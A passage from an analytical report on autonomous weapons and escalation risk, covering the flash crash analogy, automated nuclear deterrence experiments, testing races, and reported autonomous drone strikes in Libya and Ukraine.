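*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before it. It found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. The selling program also followed its instructions. Nothing had to malfunction for the market to crash, which is why the case appeals to people who worry about autonomous weapons. But machines reacting to each other were only part of the cause. Someone had also chosen to sell a huge number of contracts in a nervous market without regard to price.

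The analogy is weakest on how the crash ended. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. By 3:08 the price was nearly back to its earlier level. The exchange could pause trading because all E-mini trading took place on its own platform.

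Markets also have a common regulator. After the flash crash of May 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced a rule for every American stock market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Trading in a share would stop for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

No one can halt two hostile navies in this way, and CNAS (2018) warned that battlefields lack such fail-safes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a military version, in which AI systems automatically restrict their own operations once fighting passes a set intensity. A navy could adopt this alone, but its boats might hold back while the enemy's kept firing. The safeguard would work better if both sides had it and each knew the other had it, but an enemy who knew the threshold could exploit it.

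Weapons are also slower than share orders. A missile flying at about the speed of sound takes five minutes to travel 100 kilometres, which may be long enough for someone to intervene before the next exchange, but only three seconds to travel one kilometre. Ammunition also runs out, and Scharre said in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that logistics constrain physical warfare, whereas cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. A "flash war" is therefore most plausible in cyberspace or between forces that are very close together, such as the neighbouring swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe.

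Regulators can learn from frequent small failures. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that minor crashes and interventions happened every day. But rival armed forces seldom see their autonomous weapons interact, and when they do, it may be in a real crisis.

### When visible automation deters

An opponent who believes that a response is automatic may decide not to provoke it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A government that threatens to fight over a small island might back down, but a weapon set to fire at any ship that crosses a line would still fire.

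In Fearon's model, a credible threat of this kind raises A's expected cost of fighting. If c_A rises from 0.04 to 0.1 in the last row of the table, the combined cost becomes 0.14 and a deal is possible again.

Sacks applies the idea to a naval blockade by uncrewed ships that attack anything coming too close. He thinks the blockade is most stable when the ships are reliable and the enemy knows it. If they are unreliable but the enemy thinks they work, the defender is bluffing, and the peace may end when the enemy finds out. Reliable ships may fail to deter an enemy who doubts them. When nobody knows what the ships will do, fear of the unknown may hold the enemy back, but Sacks expects a convincing demonstration to deter better than secrecy. He also suggests that openly switching weapons to autonomous mode could signal determination.

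Outsiders can't see whether a defender's ships are acting alone. The defender can announce that they are, but it would say the same if it were bluffing. A demonstration can show that the ships are able to act alone, but not that they are doing so today. Even a tripwire that everyone understands can't deter a ship that drifts across the line because its engine has failed. Sacks himself cites wargames in which machines were worse than people at interpreting signals.

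### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a threat more effective. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Putin keeps control of the decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect such an attack.

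They surveyed two samples of the public and 117 Members of Parliament. Each member of the public read one version, while each MP read both in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
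| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defied the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Automation made the MPs less willing to defy Putin, but they did not think it made a nuclear attack more likely. This supports the claim that automated threats can deter, but not the explanation that they deter because people find them more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of the risk when a machine was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that MPs may have found it easier to justify backing down from an unprecedented kind of threat. The first explanation would fit the view that uncertainty makes leaders cautious, but the survey did not ask MPs how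 sure they were.

The results for the public depended partly on wording. The 2023 version included a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped it from the later surveys, and in the second public sample the effect on support for defying the threat was no longer statistically significant.

Threats can also backfire. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), reported that automated threats made the public more fearful of Russia and more supportive of military spending than vague threats did. But the first public sample showed no significant difference on these questions between automated threats and explicit threats that left the decision to Putin. The backlash therefore seems to come from threatening nuclear war openly, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision.

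A sample of 117 is small, and MPs who read both versions may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. Answering a survey is also much easier than deciding whether to risk a nuclear war. It is unclear whether the results apply to conventional weapons, because an automated boat could cause far less destruction than a nuclear weapon, and its owner could use it without risking national ruin.

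For early deployments, the study's most important limit is that respondents were told British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on. The frigate's captain would not have that confirmation. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system is on could weaken a threat, and they leave its effect to future research. A follow-up could replace the nuclear weapons with armed boats and vary how certain the intelligence is, from a confirmed report to only the rival's own announcement.

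## Not knowing what the technology makes possible

Nobody yet knows how well autonomous weapons can perform, or how soon they will reach that level. A navy could learn everything about a rival's autonomous boats today and still not know what such boats will be able to do in two years, and neither would the rival. Spying and candour can reduce a state's ignorance of an opponent's arsenal because the opponent already knows what it has, but neither side yet knows how the technology will develop.

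Several nuclear powers rely on submarines hidden at sea to retaliate after an attack, and experts disagree about whether drones could find them. According to Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), some experts think that large swarms could track the submarines, while others reply that a drone's sensors probably can't detect a deeply submerged vessel, that batteries limit the search, and that the ocean is too big. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz still thought it far from clear in 2026 that the oceans would become transparent enough to reveal the submarines. Johnson warns that the belief that submarines are exposed would create distrust between nuclear rivals, whether or not it is true.

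Forecasts of AI progress have been unreliable. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 to almost 85. AI systems were doing such research by 2026, years before the earliest of those dates. Progress in one field may not carry over to another, so this doesn't show that a drone can now recognise a lorry through smoke. A military planner therefore has to take seriously a very wide range of possible capabilities.

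### Shared doubt and opposing beliefs

Shared uncertainty need not cause war. Suppose A has a new weapon that gives it a 0.8 chance of winning a war if the weapon works and a 0.4 chance if it fails. If both sides think it equally likely to work or fail, both put A's chance of winning at

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

Neither side knows whether the weapon works, but they agree on the odds, so by Fearon's formula they can reach a deal.

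Now suppose that A is 90% sure the weapon will work, while B thinks the chance is 20%. A puts its own chance of winning at 0.76, and B puts A's chance at 0.48. If fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize, A will accept no less than 0.66 of the prize and B will concede no more than 0.58, so no deal is acceptable to both.

The weapon changes A's chance of winning by 0.4, so the two sides' estimates of that chance differ by 0.4 times the difference in their confidence in the weapon. With these costs, bargaining fails only if their confidence differs by more than 50 percentage points. If the weapon changed A's chance by only 0.1, no disagreement about it could prevent a deal. The danger therefore arises when a weapon would be decisive if it worked and its owner is far more confident in it than the rival is.

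Doubt may also make governments more cautious. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises a study by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, which found that states tend to stay out of wars whose outcome is uncertain. But the study focused on uncertainty created by third countries, and doubt about a weapon may not have the same effect.

Two sides can agree about what a new weapon will do and still go to war before it arrives, as Bas and Coe (2011) showed with a model in *Arms Diffusion and War*. Suppose both sides are certain that A's weapon will work next year and raise A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.8. A war today is worth 0.5 to B. Once A has the weapon, it will demand at least 0.7, leaving B at most 0.3. Unless A can commit to a more generous deal, B does better by attacking now. Doubt about the technology weakens this motive. If the weapon has only a 20% chance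 of working, B could get as much as 0.62 on average by waiting.

### Why governments reach different conclusions

*Learning When to Fight* (Tchaouchev, 2025) argues that governments can easily disagree about a new weapon. Assessing one is difficult and partly a matter of luck. German scientists in the Second World War wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a nuclear reactor, and setbacks like this helped convince them that they could not build a bomb in time. A weapon's value also depends on tactics that nobody has tried. French officers in 1940 knew something of German ideas about tanks, but their own army used tanks to support infantry, and they underestimated how mobile the German ones would be. Branches of the same military may also exaggerate or belittle a weapon to protect their budgets.

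A government can also come to know more than its rival by testing its weapon in secret. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) modelled a government that can pay to learn its own strength before a rival makes it a final offer. If learning is too expensive, neither side knows more than the other and peace holds.

In the earlier example, a secret test can upset this. While A knows no more about its weapon than B does, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, and B can offer that much. After a test, A would know whether war is worth 0.7 or 0.3, and it would reject 0.5 if the weapon worked. If B is sure that A has tested, B's best choice is to offer only 0.3 and gamble that the test failed. But if A has not tested, it still values war at 0.5 and rejects the offer, so war starts because B overestimated how much A knew.

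Gibilisco and colleagues find that war is most likely when secret learning is moderately expensive, because the rival then can't tell whether it has happened. An owner needs to test its weapon to learn how reliable it is, but testing in secret can make a peaceful settlement harder to reach.

### Cannons after 1453

If opposing beliefs about a weapon cause fighting, a public demonstration of the weapon should reduce the fighting. Tchaouchev looked for this effect in medieval Europe. Cannons had existed since 1326 but for a long time were inferior to catapults. By the early 1440s they could break down castle walls, although few rulers had noticed. In 1453 the Ottomans used up to 70 cannons to breach the land walls of Constantinople, which no besieging army had broken through in a thousand years.

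News of how the Ottomans had taken Constantinople in 1453 travelled slowly, and the first Greek refugees reached England only in 1455. Tchaouchev collected records of 357 sieges in Western and Central Europe between 1443 and 1463 and estimated the cost of travelling from Constantinople to each church diocese. Dioceses that were cheaper to reach, which probably heard the details sooner, had fewer sieges after 1453. A diocese with a travel cost one standard deviation lower had about one fewer siege over the next decade. The difference faded as the news reached everyone.

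Sieges seem to have become less common where people knew about cannons because defenders surrendered earlier, which suggests that cannons did not simply encourage attackers. The resulting peace was not necessarily gentler. At Bamburgh Castle in 1464, the besiegers displayed their guns and threatened to execute a member of the garrison for each shot that damaged the wall. The defenders gave up after the first volley.

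Tchaouchev acknowledges that near and distant dioceses may already have been diverging before 1453, and the ten-year result is only marginally significant with all his controls. Agreement about cannons may not be the whole explanation. As he notes, a defender's secret stock of food matters much less if the walls will fall in a day, so the cannons' overwhelming power could have made bargaining easier.

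Autonomous weapons may be harder to demonstrate than cannons. A cannon that broke one strong wall would probably break others, but a battle between drones shows how one version of the software performed against one enemy, and the next update may change the result. Combat still corrects some beliefs. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) note in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on new technologies and nuclear stability that the advanced missiles and cyberweapons used in Ukraine did not perform as forecasters had predicted before the war.

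### A game about testing

Uncertainty about what is possible may also affect how long owners test. Johnson argues that the fear of rivals getting ahead could lead even conservative militaries to field unreliable weapons. A simple game shows when this would happen. Two states are each developing an autonomous weapon, and each must either test it fully or rush it into service. Illustrative payoffs to one of them are below, with higher numbers being better.

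| | The other side tests fully | The other side rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 3 | 0 |
| Rush a weapon that works anyway | 4 | 1 |
| Rush a weapon that proves unreliable | 2 | 1 |

If rushed weapons work, each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other state tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state rushes. Both states therefore rush and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. Promising to test would not help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

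If rushed weapons are unreliable, a state that expects its rival to test does better by testing too, because its payoff is 3 if it tests and 2 if it rushes. Assurance that the rival will test is then enough to persuade a state to test. With these payoffs, a state should test if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. But mutual suspicion can still lead both to rush.

Neither state knows in advance which version of the game it is playing. If a rushed weapon has probability *w* of working, rushing alone is worth 2 + 2*w* on average, which is more than 3 when *w* is above 0.5. A government that thinks its rushed weapon will probably work will therefore rush even if it is certain that its rival will test. Excessive early optimism, the first stage of Horowitz's model, could thus prevent assurance from solving the problem.

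More information about rivals may not help. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states that trade safety for performance. When their capabilities are revealed, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are close may compete harder. Hostility also matters. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable.

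### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar choice on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

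The experimenters predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect how people played, but the data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were considerably more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Many players seemed to copy their opponent instead of always rushing, which fits the version of the game in which assurance matters.

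The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen safely, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most complete models. The experimenters found all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. Setbacks also affected only the player who took the risk, whereas an unreliable weapon can kill other people.

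### Whether militaries would cut corners

Horowitz doubts that armed forces would rush. He writes that "militaries want their systems to work", and a weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well. Armed forces have strict testing procedures, and in the United States the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems has held back its adoption. In terms of the game, he thinks militaries know that a rushed weapon would probably give them a payoff of 2.

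He also argues that the risk depends on the pace of progress. If AI improves quickly, weapons may be reliable by the time armies want them. If it improves slowly, armies will see that the weapons aren't ready. The risk is greatest between these cases, when there is enough enthusiasm to field a system that still has major flaws.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that talk of a race is exaggerated. The definition he uses requires rivals' total military spending to grow abnormally fast, typically by more than 10% a year. One estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Even doubling it would have raised total spending by less than 1%. The estimate is now old, but the argument would still hold if AI spending had grown a lot since then.

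Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. He still fears a "race to the bottom" on safety. Militaries want dependable weapons, but they also accept accidents as part of their work. Accidents caused nearly 32% of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. With a new technology, militaries are accepting an accident rate that nobody knows.

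Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Scharre thinks slow bureaucracy is no protection either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

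These examples show that a military can skip tests even though it wants its weapons to work. They are weaker evidence that it does so because of foreign rivals. The V-22's programme manager blamed a funding deadline, so an agreement with another country would not have helped. Domestic deadlines may threaten the testing of autonomous weapons as much as competition with China does.

Scharre wants governments to avoid the phrase "AI arms race" because a rival who believes there is one has more reason to rush. The White House still called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the supposed race with China is neither real nor worth running. But in the game, each government's choice depends on whether it expects the other to rush, and such slogans can encourage that expectation even if they are wrong.

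### Cheap chips and more owners

The game has two players, but the parts for autonomous weapons are available to many more. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) point out that the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition, tracks its targets with a Jetson TX2, a small computing module made by the American company Nvidia. Civilian robots also use such modules.

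Simmons-Edler and colleagues also examined the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its maker listed a requirement of 100 trillion operations a second, which matches a newer Jetson module. The limit in the US export controls then in force was 4,800 trillion, 48 times as many. Those controls were aimed at the much more powerful chips that run large AI models, and a state could equip a drone like the V-Bat while staying far below the limit. They expected Chinese companies to be able to make an equivalent module soon, and noted that much of the necessary software was free.

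A drone's chip limits how much computing it can do but reveals little about how well the drone fights. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality of military training data to be the main constraint, and outsiders can't see how good that data is. An analyst who finds a Jetson module in a drone's wreckage therefore can't tell whether the drone's owner has a crude tracker or a weapon that can choose targets reliably.

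Smaller countries can already surprise larger ones. Trinkunas and Lin note that Ukraine quickly developed sea drones, interceptor drones and long-range strike drones, and effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet. Human pilots flew most of the drones in that war, so the case is better evidence of what a smaller country can achieve with new technology than of what autonomy can do. Trinkunas and Lin add that the damage Ukraine inflicted may make other aggressors hesitate to attack a weaker neighbour.

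Assurance gets harder as the number of owners grows. Suppose one rushing rival is enough to spoil the benefits of testing, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of testing fully. With one rival, a state can be 90% confident that testing is the right choice. With seven, the chance that all of them test is only 48%, just below the 50% needed in the game, so the state should rush. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies racing to build human-level AI. Above a certain number of competitors, the companies race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off on average.

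## What is known of the first combat uses

Combat should reduce uncertainty about a new weapon. Its owner learns whether it works outside the test range, opponents see how it behaves, and other governments learn what is possible. The best-known reports of autonomous weapons in combat come from Libya in 2020, eastern Ukraine in 2024 and the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. All three reports lack facts that testers would routinely record, such as how many targets the software examined and how many it got wrong.

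### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. A person can steer it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. In late March 2020, the Turkish-backed Libyan government in Tripoli began an offensive against the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply convoys. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link between operator and munition.

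Newspapers took this to mean that robots had killed people on their own for the first time. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for law students, reprints the panel's paragraphs along with a sceptical article by the journalist James Vincent. He pointed out that the panel never states outright that a Kargu-2 killed anyone while acting alone. The panel's use of "or" means that piloted drones may have made the attacks, and a drone that can work without a link to its operator may still have had one.

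The panel's phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, though Vincent took it to mean Haftar's troops. The passage therefore gives no count of people killed by any drone, autonomous or not. The fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, so it would be hard to tell which weapon had killed whom.

There is little evidence that the Kargu-2 operated autonomously. Trimble, in *UN*, an article for the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, noted that the panel's footnote cited a single confidential source. Wreckage could prove that a Kargu-2 was present, but not whether it was in autonomous mode. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that observers on the ground could hardly have told whether an operator was connected.

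Turkey denied the claim. EurAsian Times reported that Özgür Güleryüz, the head of STM, the state-owned company that makes the drone, said an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel the attack before the drone strikes. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir said Turkey attacks only targets it has identified with complete certainty, but conceded that Turkey could field the autonomous capability if it wanted to. That concession would normally count for more than the denial, but Turkey sells the drone and benefits if customers think it is advanced.

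STM's advertising also leaves it uncertain whether the Kargu acted alone in 2020. In 2025 STM called a version of the drone "fully autonomous", although it made its final dive in the field test "under operator control". STM (2026) later announced that a swarm of 20 Kargus had destroyed targets autonomously in a live-ammunition exercise. The announcement makes it more plausible that the drone can act alone now, but it is weak evidence about what an earlier model did in 2020.

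Libya mainly illustrates uncertainty about an opponent's weapons. Haftar's soldiers had no obvious way to know whether a person was controlling the drones, and UN investigators, who had a year to investigate, had to rely on one informant.

UNIDIR thought the drones would probably have failed constantly in such a complex environment. It concluded that the first users of these weapons would be groups with little concern for accidental harm, not rich and cautious states. If so, the argument that uncertainty makes armed forces careful has an important exception. But UNIDIR had no record of the drones' failures. And if the Turkish denials are true, people kept control of every attack, and the case is an example of caution.

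### Ten drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier. Ukrainian forces had launched ten quadcopters at the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*.

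Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy explaining that the drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video, so nobody watched the attack. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The story depends on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably won't, because Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Kokhanovskyy's role is also unclear. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* describes the drones as his company's, but PCWPlus's Hungarian article *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports him saying that his present company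 did not take part, though he knows about the project first-hand.

Accounts also differ on what makes the drones operate autonomously. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, the flight instructor Roman Svitan describes "Terminator" as software that takes over when a drone loses its radio link. In Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones had no radio link, and people decided before launch that they would hunt for targets on their own. The difference matters for safety because a fallback mode could start when and where the operator did not choose.

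### Measuring errors without a video link

Kokhanovskyy said of the test, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," but the result he reported is less impressive. If "a couple" means two, the later flights found three targets for ten drones. Several drones may have hit the same truck. Others may have crashed, found nothing, or dived at something the pilots didn't notice afterwards. The owner can't tell which of these happened, so it can't calculate how often the software attacked the wrong thing.

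Even less is known about targets that the drones should have attacked but ignored. Counting them would require knowing who and what was in the area during the search, and a reconnaissance flight can only show what was there later. By then, a wounded soldier may have crawled away or a second truck may have driven off.

Reconnaissance also shows what happened but not why. A burnt-out truck looks the same whether the software recognised it as a truck or mistook it for a tank. Artillery could have killed the two soldiers before the drones arrived. They might also have been trying to surrender, and there is no video to rule that out.

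Mistakes may be harder to find than successes, which would make the weapon seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a group of drones makes ten attacks, eight on real targets and two on rocks or tree stumps. Pilots who fly over later find 80% of the hits on real targets but only 30% of the craters beside rocks or stumps. On average they will count 6.4 correct attacks and 0.6 mistakes, an apparent error rate of about 9%, when the true rate is 20%.

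A perfect result would not have shown much either. Under the 95% confidence bound used for weapons tests, the error rate could still be as high as 26% after ten correct attacks out of ten, and 63% after three out of three. These figures are too favourable because they assume independent trials, and the ten drones presumably shared software and weather.

The test is therefore the clearest case of an owner remaining uncertain about its weapon after using it in combat. Drones with a video link add to their owner's record with every flight. If drones send nothing back, their owner could fly thousands of missions and still have little more than a list of wrecks, so early deployment of such a weapon could last a long time.

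Small Wars Journal notes that, without operator logs or video, investigators may be unable to determine whether an attack complied with the law of war or who was responsible for it.

Kokhanovskyy said that government restrictions had kept the project from advancing since the test. Ukraine bans AI from making the final attack on people by itself, although officials were discussing looser rules with arms companies in 2026. One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* concluded instead that the test must have shown humans to be militarily more effective. Either explanation could account for why the weapon's owner tried it once and put it aside. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the case supports the view that states can be cautious even in a desperate war, though the caution came from a rule about machines killing people and may not reflect doubts about reliability.

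### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* published an investigation in August. *NYT* (2026), by the independent Russian news site Meduza, summarises the evidence that the drone responsible was operating autonomously.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that a pilot normally flies by radio. This one had a camera but no antenna. It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found that the drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that the module is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

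Radio silence alone would not prove autonomy, because a drone that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable would be just as silent. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that Russia was also testing a Molniya of this kind. The contents of the minicomputer are better evidence. Its memory was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course, and they said they could tell from the code which kinds of targets it was trained to recognise.

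This is much more physical evidence than in the other two cases, but most of what outsiders could check came from drones that had failed. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two that had not exploded, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A drone that works destroys much of the evidence about itself. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that an intercepted AI Molniya had a circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the top cover. Investigators will therefore tend to learn most about duds and shot-down drones, which may not be typical.

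### Choosing a target and missing it

Operators reportedly sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out the propane tanks. The Insider reported that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to manoeuvre around a nearby building and exploded there.

The three deaths resulted from a navigation failure, which can also happen to an ordinary cruise missile or a piloted drone, so they are not evidence that the software mistook people for propane tanks. It is also unclear whether this was an unintended engagement, since the drone was apparently still heading for the target its users had chosen when it exploded.

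A more reliable drone might not have saved anyone, because if it had hit the propane tanks, the explosion could have killed the same three people and others. The danger to civilians came first from the decision to attack a petrol station in a city, and better software would have made the attack more effective.

León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim" (Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). They did not choose a particular propane tank, but they did choose the petrol station. Whether the drone was autonomous under the Pentagon's definition would depend on how strictly the software limited its search to that station. A drone that would attack any propane tank it detected on the way is autonomous, while one that could only choose among the tanks at the station is closer to a semi-autonomous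 homing missile. Ukrainian officials have described the software's training but not where its search began.

The case involves all three uncertainties to some extent. The Russian unit had no link to the drone, so it could not watch it fail and may have learned what happened from Ukrainian news reports. Ukraine, by contrast, learned something from captured code about which targets to protect, which is useful at least until Russia updates or encrypts the software.

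Ukraine can't jam a drone that doesn't use radio, but it can still shoot one down without predicting what its software will do. Euromaidan Press reported three days after the strike that interceptor drones had shot one down for the first time.

For other governments, the strike is evidence of what cheap parts make possible. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross observed that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, away from civilians and under close supervision. None of these conditions held in Zaporizhzhia. According to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), Beskrestnov said the day after the strike that it was only a matter of time before Russia put AI into its Shahed attack drones too.

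Ukraine had meanwhile resumed its own experiments, after caution had stopped an earlier project. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said its forces were testing in Russian-occupied Crimea AI that selects targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by August 2026. Both armies were thus testing such weapons during the war.

### A school in Minab

A strike in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel is a different kind of case. It killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to a November 2026 *Newsweek* article, press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by then. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault.

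Small Wars Journal says that American practice is for a person to make the final decision on a strike. If that happened at Minab, the strike was not an accident with an autonomous weapon. It might be an example of automation bias, depending on what the software recommended and whether anybody checked it.

### Why the reports do not give an accident rate

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of uses. The three cases supply neither number.

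| | Libya, 2020 | Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of the claim | One confidential informant | One drone manufacturer | Ukrainian officials and investigators |
| Weapons acting alone | Unknown, possibly none | 10 | About 6 in the group |
| Reported deaths | No figure for these weapons | "A couple of soldiers" | 3 civilians |
| Known attacks on the wrong kind of target | None | None | None |
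| Public record of what the software saw | None | None | Stored terrain images and code, but no record of the final flight |

The row of "none" for wrong targets is not reassuring, because in each case nobody was in a position to notice such a mistake.

Public information about Zaporizhzhia is consistent with failure rates that differ by more than a factor of a hundred. Ukraine says that Russia has tested autonomous drones there since May, and there were 67 days from the start of May to the strike. If Russia launched one such drone a day, one fatal navigation failure in 67 flights is a rate of 1.5%. If it launched ten a day, the rate falls to 0.15%. If it launched one a day and ten similar failures went unreported, the rate is about 16%.

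It is also unclear what counts as an accident. A dud is a failure for the Russian army, but it spares people nearby. A drone that hits a building might count as an accident, a miss or collateral damage. An army that counted only attacks on its own troops would make its weapon appear very safe, so researchers would need to settle on a definition before combining reports from different armies.

Missing reports could bias an estimate of accident risk in either direction. Journalists are more likely to cover a drone that kills civilians in a city than one that dives into an empty field, so many harmless failures will go uncounted. Successes are also easy to miss, because autonomous weapons that work properly won't look out of the ordinary, as Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst who helped bring the Libyan case to public attention, pointed out in 2021. An observer who sees a drone hit a truck will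 usually assume that somebody was flying it.

The people who know more have reasons to be selective. Armies have reason to hide their drones' failures from the enemy. Ukrainian officials decided which Russian wreckage reporters saw, and they benefit if foreign governments worry about Western chips in Russian weapons. Ukraine also has reason to play down its own test, which is hard to reconcile with its public position. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and spoke while officials were discussing whether to relax the rules on drones. The UN panel's informant may have had no motive to mislead, but outsiders can't judge the motives of an anonymous source.

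These motives cast more doubt on some claims than on others. The photographs of the Nvidia modules are strong evidence that the two unexploded drones carried computers capable of running recognition software. The evidence for what the code would have attacked is the word of the Ukrainian experts who read it, and any account of what the fatal drone detected in its last seconds is an inference.

Better records would be hard to get from this type of weapon. The recorders that Altmann and Sauer proposed could work on a patrol boat that returns to port, but a drone that explodes would probably destroy its recorder. The drone could transmit a picture just before it attacks, but that would require an antenna and might reveal the drone to the enemy. An owner could instead send a piloted camera drone to follow each group during the first missions and count every attack, including attacks where there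 was no target. Some of the drones could also carry cameras in place of warheads and return with a record of what they would have hit.

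## How an accident or a misreading can lead to escalation

Suppose an armed, uncrewed boat fires a missile at a rival navy's frigate and kills ten sailors, although nobody ordered an attack. The accident leads to a wider conflict only if the frigate's government responds with force and neither side then stops the fighting. The government's response will depend largely on whether it believes somebody ordered the attack.

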